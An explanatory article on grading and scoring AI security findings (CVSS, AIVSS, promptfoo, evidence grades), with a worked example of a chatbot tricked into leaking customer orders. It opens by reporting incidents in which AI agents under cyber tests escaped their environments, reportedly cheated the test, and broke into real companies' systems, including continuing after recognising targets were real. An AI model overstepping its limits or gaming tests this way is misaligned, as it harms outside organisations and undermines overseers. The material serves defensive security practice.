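The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure it. They got out of the test environment, used exposed credentials they found on the internet, and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat the test. No user had talked a model out of a refusal, so both of Hugging Face's early guesses were wrong, and a search for a jailbreak would have found nothing.

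The table separates the consequences by kind and by who confirmed them.

| What happened | Who confirmed it | Kind of consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents downloaded four private code repositories and a 731 MB private file from a user's account | OpenAI | Exposure |
| Hugging Face rebuilt compromised servers and replaced stolen credentials | Hugging Face | Impact |
| Agents altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a release | OpenAI | Impact, apparently minor |
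| OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs | OpenAI | Impact on OpenAI |
| Agents destroyed Hugging Face's cloud resources | Nobody | Projected only |

The last row is a consequence that the agents might have caused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a "dry run", a simulation that changes nothing. Most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions failed. Multiplying the number of actions by the access the agents gained would therefore greatly overstate the harm.

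Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the cost of its recovery. The cost to OpenAI is also hard to isolate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes its stronger safeguards partly to the break-in and partly to the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI would presumably have paid for some of those safeguards anyway, so only the extra spending is an impact of the incident.

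An earlier episode in the same research network is a simpler case of impact without exposure. Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made OpenAI's internal software package server unavailable. OpenAI took the server offline the next day and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents had also obtained administrator access to the server, but the outage would have counted as impact even if they had read nothing.

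Some early accounts named the wrong victim or understated the losses. Modal Labs, a cloud company, said that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems, but Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised, according to Forlini. The agent had entered an unsecured application run by one of Modal's customers. The Peak's *We read the OpenAI-Hugging Face technical report* opens with the claim that "No customer data was lost". OpenAI had said only that its own customers' data was not affected, and the same technical report describes the download of a Hugging Face user's private file.

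Such corrections are normal in a long investigation. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changing a claim silently would be a failure, because a dated correction preserves a record of what each organisation knew and when.

### Three companies that Anthropic's models reached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. There were three victims, because four of the runs affected the same organisation.

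In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left internet access enabled.

| Model | What Anthropic reports | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data | How many rows the model read |
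| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one company to go further | What happened on the other 14 systems |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application | What the company lost |

The first two cases include confirmed exposures, because the models took real credentials. There is less evidence of impact. Unauthorised code ran on other people's machines, and Anthropic was working with two of the companies to repair the damage, but it reports no stolen money, outage or destroyed records. At least one of the 15 systems was a security firm's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, so the figure should not be read as 15 harmed companies.

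Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so the intruder had more information than the owners, as in the Medicare case. In the company's favour, it voluntarily disclosed incidents that nobody else had reported. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models and would have access to all the transcripts.

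The outcome depended on both the open internet connection and the models' behaviour. None of the three break-ins could have occurred with the connection closed, and Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, which probably made the first break-in worse. The internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

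As in the Hugging Face case, nobody had used a jailbreak. The models still had their safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often such a model would attack a real company. The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude *could have* obtained access, and the total doesn't show how many of them put a model in the same situation as the six.

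Anthropic itself was also affected. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated summary, mentions a temporary halt in AI training. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that two disclosures in nine days, by OpenAI and Anthropic, don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

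### Many findings, few recorded losses

Both sets of break-ins happened during tests at AI developers, and neither involved prompt injection, the attack that security practitioners fear most. OWASP again put prompt injection first in its list of risks on 4 August, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone.

The ranking can differ this much from the incident record because of how OWASP calculates it. According to Invicti, a security company, a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. If, as a simplification, each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 for its votes and another for its incidents, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would score 0.75. It would rank above a risk with a vote of 0.6 and the worst possible incident record, which would score 0.70.

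OWASP explains the gap by arguing that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, since a danger that people constantly guard against may do little visible damage. But the argument is hard to test, because its supporters could take many incidents as proof of the danger and few incidents as proof of good defence. Comparing similar companies with weak and strong defences would be more informative than another vote. If OWASP is right, those with weak defences should suffer noticeably more successful injections.

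Alternatively, practitioners may overestimate prompt injection, perhaps because it is easy to demonstrate and has no complete fix. Attackers may still find stolen passwords easier to use. The low count could also be partly due to how cases are categorised. Prompt injection is a method, while "sensitive information disclosure", second on the list, is a result. If a malicious email makes an assistant leak a mailbox, a database could include the case in either category. The public record isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

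It is also unclear how many of the recorded incidents involved a loss. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the data behind the list consisted of 7,714 "real incidents in public vulnerability databases", of which 6,639 were detailed enough to use. These databases record flaws, and a flaw that a researcher reported and a vendor fixed may never have harmed anyone. In the OECD's terms, many of these entries could be hazards. A public dataset of similar size, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), explicitly combines 7,725 "real-world and research incidents", though it may not be the one OWASP used.

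OWASP (2026)'s announcement of the list quotes Jaimin Patel of Palo Alto Networks, one of its sponsors, as saying that the list demonstrates an evolution "from theoretical attacks to real-world incidents". The first entry is poor evidence for that. Misinformation is better evidence, because OWASP names it among the top risks by number of incidents, but it ranks only seventh.

Figures from penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems, are even further from a count of losses. *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, a press release from Edgescan, which sells such tests, says that prompt injection is "already in the wild", a phrase security people normally use for attacks by real criminals. Its evidence is that prompt injection ranks among the ten most common serious findings on companies' internal systems, and that jailbreaks make up 8 per cent of the complex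 critical flaws Edgescan's testers found in 2025.

These results show that the weaknesses exist in working products. The 8 per cent is a share of findings, so it could double because testers looked harder for jailbreaks or because companies fixed other flaws. It doesn't measure how much money anyone lost, how long a service was down or how many customers were harmed. Edgescan's testers could hardly have collected those figures, because a well-run penetration test is supposed to stop before it causes any loss.

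## Writing the report: combining grade, rate, reach and severity

Two AI findings with the same score can call for completely different responses. A single score from 0 to 10 still makes it easy for a manager to sort 200 open findings, and security teams already use one, the CVSS base score, for ordinary software flaws.

### What goes into a CVSS base score

In CVSS version 3.1, an assessor fills in eight inputs. Four concern how easy the flaw is to exploit, and three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, raises the score if the attack affects anything outside the flawed component's security authority.

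Suppose any logged-in customer can trick the retailer's chatbot into printing a stranger's order. An assessor would probably rate this as a simple remote attack that needs an ordinary account and no action by the victim, with a high loss of confidentiality and no other impact. The exploitability score is then 2.835 and the impact score 3.595, and CVSS rounds their total up to 6.5 ("Medium"). If the assessor decides that the chatbot and the order database fall under separate authorities, the scope changes and the score rises to 7.7 ("High"). CVSS 4.0 replaces scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems the attack affects.

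If the assessor took the claim at face value, she would get the same 6.5 from a single screenshot as she would after criminals had robbed a hundred customers. The base score also has no input for the reproduction rate. CVSS has optional fields for the state of the evidence, such as those Microsoft filled in for SearchLeak, but people usually quote the base score alone.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillVetBench* that CVSS also has no input for how easily outsiders' text can hijack a model. Their public leaderboard rates "skills", add-ons for AI agents. Skills in its data-exposure category score only 1.84 on CVSS, yet the language model used to review them classifies them as suspicious. The leaderboard shows the CVSS score, a separate agent-risk score and a verdict side by side, because a combined score would hide such disagreements. All three ratings come from a model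 that reads a skill's files without running them, so they are judgements about what the skill might do, not evidence that it has done it.

### AIVSS and its ten factors

OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. Version 0.8 starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten features of the agent:

1. It acts without human approval.
2. It has broad or powerful tools.
3. Natural language controls what it does.
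4. It uses information about its surroundings to make decisions.
5. Its behaviour varies when the input stays the same.
6. Its decisions are hard to trace.
7. It keeps memory between sessions.
8. It can take on different identities or roles.
9. It works with other agents.
10. It can modify itself.

Each feature scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The calculation then has two steps:

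uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

In AIVSS, the threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has a working demonstration and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 with weak or no defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. Earlier versions of AIVSS used a different formula, so a report that quotes a score should name the version.

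In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the ten AIVSS factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and moves the finding from Low to High. OWASP advises the team to restrict the agent rather than focus on the underlying flaw. AIVSS therefore gives more weight to reachable authority than CVSS does.

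The result is still one number. The attack on the assistant would score 4.7 if it were only theoretical, and also if somebody had demonstrated it but the team had strong, tested defences. In the first case somebody should find out whether the attack works, while in the second the team should keep its defences in place.

The first real attack would raise the score only from 7.1 to 7.2. OWASP justifies the small difference by arguing that an attack written in ordinary language is ready to use as soon as somebody publishes it. That is a reasonable view of how likely an attack is, but it makes the score almost useless for telling whether one has occurred.

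The factors can also produce a high score when the flaw's own severity is low. An agent whose factors add up to 9 would score 8.7, or High, on a flaw with a CVSS score of zero. The factor for variable behaviour is odd too, because an agent that always obeys an injected order could score lower on it than one that obeys occasionally, although the first is easier to attack.

OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings, but equal gaps between scores don't represent equal differences in risk. It tells assessors not to average them, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. The same caution applies to the inputs, since nothing establishes that "limited" autonomy is half as dangerous as full autonomy, or that limited autonomy matters as much as limited memory. All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up High or Critical, although four start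 at Medium or Low on CVSS, so a team that scored its agents this way might struggle to rank its findings by score.

### Labels for the state of the evidence

Some scales record how much is known. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) published a guide to SSVC, a method in which an analyst follows a decision tree to set a priority for repair. One branch concerns exploitation and has three values. MITRE, a US non-profit, has added a more recent scale to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each technique in the catalogue now has a maturity label, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a filter that lets users sort techniques by this label.

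| Scale | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| SSVC exploitation | One vulnerability at a given time | None: no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration. Public PoC: a public demonstration or well-known method exists. Active: credible public evidence of attacks |
| ATLAS maturity | A technique, wherever anyone uses it | Feasible: works in research. Demonstrated: works in a test on a realistic system. Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident |
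| Evidence grade | One finding in one system | Potential jailbreak, confirmed vulnerability, confirmed exposure, confirmed impact |

SSVC's exploitation values depend on what is public. If the retailer proves with two test accounts that its chatbot leaks orders, and tells nobody, the value is still "None". It would probably stay that way even if the retailer's private logs showed a theft, because "Active" requires shared evidence and credible public reporting. CISA says that answers should be time-stamped, which is good practice for any of these labels. It also provides no "unknown" value in its guide, and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. That works for conventional flaws with a long history, but analysts have much less history to draw on for AI agents.

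SSVC leaves some room for reproduction rates. Under technical impact, an analyst chooses "Partial" if the attacker has only a low chance of total control, where "low" means that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to overcome the odds. By that definition, a 2 per cent success rate isn't low if the attacker can send a thousand emails.

The ATLAS labels are useful background for a report, but they can't determine its grade. The label "Realized" means that an attacker has used the technique against somebody. A tester who copies that label into her report on the retailer's chatbot would be presenting another company's incident as evidence about that chatbot.

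### Tools that put different grades under one label

Tenable's documentation for its AI monitoring product lists "malicious jailbreak" as an example of a Critical finding, along with confirmed leakage of credentials and full theft of personal or payment-card data. It rates attempted prompt injections and partial leaks of personal data as High. A separate table, for rules that customers can adjust, also rates confirmed prompt injections as High, so an attempt and a success can get the same label.

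This is defensible for an alert. Tenable describes the categories as expected potential risk, and a security team may want to investigate a jailbreak as quickly as a leak. The labels become misleading when someone later counts the year's Critical alerts and reports the total as the number of serious breaches.

*Risk Scoring* describes how Promptfoo, a tool that runs automated attacks against language-model applications, scores risk from 0 to 10 by adding four parts. The type of attack sets a base impact of at most 4 points, and the success rate adds at most 4 more. The other two parts together add at most 2 points, depending on how easily a person could carry out the attack.

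In the first worked example, a model produces content about self-harm in 2 of 10 attempts and scores 7.44. In the second, a prompt injection extracts data in 7 of 10 attempts and scores 7.19. The first attack is less reliable but ranks higher because its type starts with 4 points and the second starts with 3. However, the documentation also lists data theft among the types that start with 4, which conflicts with the second example. A third example scores 5.65 and is labeled "High", although the published bands would make it Medium.

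Promptfoo is right to include the success rate, but its base impact is the same whether the stolen data was a planted test record or a table of real customer records. The decimals also suggest more precision than ten attempts can provide. With 2 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 51 per cent, so the first example could score anywhere from about 7.0 to 8.4 under promptfoo's formula.

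### How the prose of a report affects its rating

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) examined how language models assign severity from a researcher's report. They collected 4,281 publicly disclosed reports from two bug bounty platforms, Huntr and HackerOne. Their test set was the 240 Huntr reports for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on every CVSS input. Eight models scored these reports under several styles of prompt.

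The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for just under 50 per cent of the reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39 per cent. The models tended to score too high, and every combination overestimated at least 45 per cent of the scores. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly classified more than one of the 25 Low reports.

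To find out why, Feng and colleagues read the models' reasoning on four reports. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could then plant a login key. The agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was "None", because the flaw disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated it "High", treating a possible next step as if it had happened. The models also mistook severe damage for a change of scope, and assumed the worst case where a report lacked details.

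The researchers then rewrote four reports under fixed headings, separating the reporter's claims from the observed effects. One report said that a user could change an account's email address without a password. From the original text, Claude Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. From the structured version, it scored the flaw 4.2. An earlier structured version, which said explicitly that nobody claimed a takeover, had scored 2.4, so wording alone changed the score by almost two points between the two structured versions.

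The study did not test human readers, so it doesn't show that a manager would make the same mistakes. Most of the models are old, the explanation rests on a handful of reports, and the flaws were largely conventional ones. A single case hints that people are also affected. Huntr's published score of 8.1 for the email flaw included the unclaimed takeover, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 3.5, but assessors can disagree for many reasons. In *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, a post for HackerOne, Gautam says that compliance teams fall back on conservative readings when a report doesn't make exploitability clear, but gives no data on how often this happens.

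Models increasingly help to sort incoming reports, so a report's author should describe what she demonstrated separately from what she thinks could follow, and say what she doesn't know. She should also describe both the ability that the attacker gains and the harmless effect that proved it, because the effect alone can understate the flaw. For example, testers often prove that they can run commands on a server by making it pause for ten seconds, but an attacker who can run commands could do much more harm than that.

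### The finding record

The record below lists these separately. Its last column contains the entries for the retailer's chatbot on Monday, when the company has only the tester's screenshot. In this version, an outside firm hosts the chatbot and needs until Thursday to supply the logs.

| Field | What to write | Monday's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who got what, and how | A customer who said she worked in the fraud department got another customer's order |
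| Boundary | Who should not be able to read or do what | Customers may read only their own orders |
| Evidence grade | One of the four, with a date | Potential jailbreak |
| Attempts and successes | Both counts and an interval, leaving out the attempt that discovered the attack | No count yet |
| Conditions | Product, model version, settings, accounts and exact wording | Live website, tester logged in, model version unknown |
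| Reachable authority | Each step, marked demonstrated, configured but untested, or assumed | Looking up any customer's order: assumed |
| Exposure evidence | Proof that the data is real, whose it is and who received it | A screenshot, which doesn't settle any of these |
| Impact evidence | The consequence, who confirmed it and what links it to the finding | Nobody has looked yet |
| Severity if exploited | The rating and the scale it comes from | Critical on a table like Microsoft's; CVSS 6.5 |
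| Unknown | Each open question, and who can answer it | Whether the order is real: the hosting firm |
| What would change the grade | Evidence that would raise or lower it | Raise: the trick works between two test accounts, or the logs match. Withdraw: the order was the tester's own |

Writing "nobody has looked yet" avoids the ambiguity of "no evidence", the phrase used in OpenAI's first email about the Medicare portal. The severity field needs the name of the scale because the two ratings disagree, and a CVSS score of 6.5 is only Medium.

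On Tuesday an engineer sets up two test accounts and plants an odd delivery note in the second account's order. She sends the tester's exact message from the first account in 40 fresh sessions, and the chatbot repeats the note in 12 of them. The code shows that the lookup tool uses an account that can open the orders of all 200,000 customers. The retailer switches off order lookups that afternoon.

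The logs arrive on Thursday and show that the tester's screenshot contained a real customer's order, and that somebody else had used a similar message to get the orders of 60 other customers. On Friday the retailer's lawyers conclude that it must notify the data protection authority. This duty is a consequence for the company, so the finding moves to confirmed impact before anyone has traced a financial loss. By the following Wednesday, the fraud team has linked three false orders to the leak, because the person who placed them quoted delivery notes from the stolen records.

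| Field | Tuesday | Thursday | Following Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence grade | Confirmed vulnerability | Confirmed exposure | Confirmed impact, since Friday |
| Attempts and successes | 12 of 40: 30%, interval 18% to 45% | Same | Same |
| Reachable authority | Reading a test account's order: demonstrated. All 200,000 customers: configured but untested | Reading real customers' orders: demonstrated for 61 | Same |
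| Exposure evidence | Logs not yet available | Logs match 61 customers' orders to two recipients | Same |
| Impact evidence | Nobody has looked yet | Fraud team has begun checking | Duty to notify; three false orders worth £1,140 |
| Unknown | Whether anyone has used the flaw | What happened in the first 60 of the chatbot's 90 days, for which no logs exist | Same, and whether two further frauds are connected |

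Most executives will read only the summary, so its wording has to change with the grade:

- **Monday:** "A tester reports that our support chatbot showed her another customer's order. We don't yet know whether the order is real. If it is, the flaw is critical. We will test the claim tomorrow and expect the logs on Thursday."
- **Tuesday:** "A logged-in customer can get our chatbot to show another customer's order. This worked in 12 of 40 attempts between our own test accounts, and an attacker could keep trying. The chatbot has access to all 200,000 customers' orders. We don't know whether anyone has used the flaw against them. We have switched off order lookups."
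- **Thursday:** "Our chatbot gave the orders of at least 61 customers to two people who had no right to them. We have logs for only 30 of the 90 days that the chatbot has been running, so the true number may be higher. We are checking for fraud."
- **Following Wednesday:** "The leak of at least 61 customers' orders led to three fraudulent orders worth £1,140, which we have refunded. Two more frauds may be connected. We notified the data protection authority on Friday."

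The figure of 200,000 belongs in Tuesday's summary because it describes what the chatbot could open. Copying it into Thursday's summary as the number of customers affected would overstate the known leak by a factor of more than 3,000.

Severity was Critical on every one of these days, so a manager who sorted only by severity would see no change between Monday's screenshot and the fraud. Sorting only by grade would have put the screenshot at the bottom of the list despite its Critical severity. It makes more sense to use severity to decide which claims to check first, and grade to decide what the company can tell people and which duties it has.

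### Regrading after a fix or an update

A fix doesn't lower a grade that describes something that has already happened. The 61 customers' orders reached strangers, and that remains true after the retailer repairs the chatbot. The record therefore needs a separate status, such as "open", "fixed" or "not retested". Different changes to the system affect different fields in the record.

| What changed | What no longer holds | What still holds |
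|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code now gives the chatbot only the logged-in customer's orders | The flaw is open | The grade, and the need to search old logs |
| The vendor updates the model or a filter | The reproduction rate | The trace of reachable authority |
| Somebody widens a tool's permissions | The trace of reachable authority | The reproduction rate |
| The "leaked" record turns out to be invented | The exposure, and any impact attributed to it | Whatever the two-account test proved |

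The amount of retesting depends on where the repair is. If ordinary code enforces the limit, an engineer can call the lookup tool directly, without the model, and check that it refuses other customers' numbers. A few tests and a reading of the code may be enough. If the retailer has only strengthened the model's instruction to refuse, she has to measure the attack's success rate again. At the old rate of 30 per cent, nine attempts would all fail only 4 per cent of the time, so nine failures are good evidence that the change helped. They don't show that the rate is now close to zero, and they apply only to the wording tested, so she should also try new attacks designed for the new version.

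If a fix depended on the old model's behaviour, a model update can reopen the finding, so its status should go back to "not retested" on the day of the update. OWASP similarly recommends rescoring an agent after a material change to its models, tools, memory or connections, and when new attack methods appear.

Somebody should also look for earlier victims before closing the finding. A June directive from CISA (2026) requires US federal agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an attacker compromised a system before the agency patched it. The retailer would have missed the 60 stolen orders if it had repaired the chatbot on Tuesday and cancelled its request for the logs.

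### Does grading by proof reward testers for going too far?

If a confirmed exposure earns a tester more money or attention than a confirmed vulnerability, she has a reason to download real customers' data. Bug bounties already pay more for severe findings, and an extra reward for proof of harm would strengthen that incentive.

The tester should therefore stop at confirmed vulnerability, which she can establish with two accounts of her own. Proof of exposure and impact should come from the owner, who has the logs and the right to read them. Companies can support this by paying for the severity of the flaw and the quality of the demonstration, with nothing extra for real records. The rules at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI already allow reports without a real victim.

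This gives the owner control over the two highest grades, and an owner who never opens the logs will never confirm an exposure. The record can't make the owner search the logs, but it can show that no search was done. "Unknown: the retailer has not searched its logs" is much harder to present as good news than "no evidence of exposure". Structured fields don't remove the incentive to exaggerate either, and Feng and colleagues warn that they give a reporter whose reward depends on severity a precise place to overstate it.

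### Does it let owners postpone urgent repairs?

An owner could mistake "potential jailbreak" or "no confirmed exposure" for permission to wait, especially if the company's policy ties repair deadlines to the evidence grade.

CISA's directive sets deadlines differently, by combining four facts: whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the attack can be automated, and whether the attack gives the attacker partial or total control. The rows below are from the full table in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

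| Known exploitation | Reachable from the internet | Automatable | Technical impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with a forensic check |

An agency can have three days to repair a flaw with no known exploitation, but 14 days to repair one that attackers have already exploited on a less accessible system. Known exploitation usually shortens the deadline, but a flaw can be urgent without it.

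The directive doesn't bind a retailer, and its test for exploitation wouldn't work for one company's chatbot because it relies on a public catalogue of exploited flaws. The other three facts still apply well. On Tuesday the retailer knew that its chatbot was on the public internet and that an attacker could send messages automatically. Before anyone had seen the logs, the directive's table would have given the retailer 14 days if access to every customer's orders counts as partial, or three days if it counts as total.

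On Monday the company didn't yet know whether there was anything to repair, but it could set a deadline for finding out. The more severe the claim, the shorter that deadline should be. If the logs had taken weeks to get and the two-account test had been impossible, it might have been sensible to switch off order lookups based only on a screenshot. A few days of extra phone calls would have done the retailer much less harm than leaving a real leak open.
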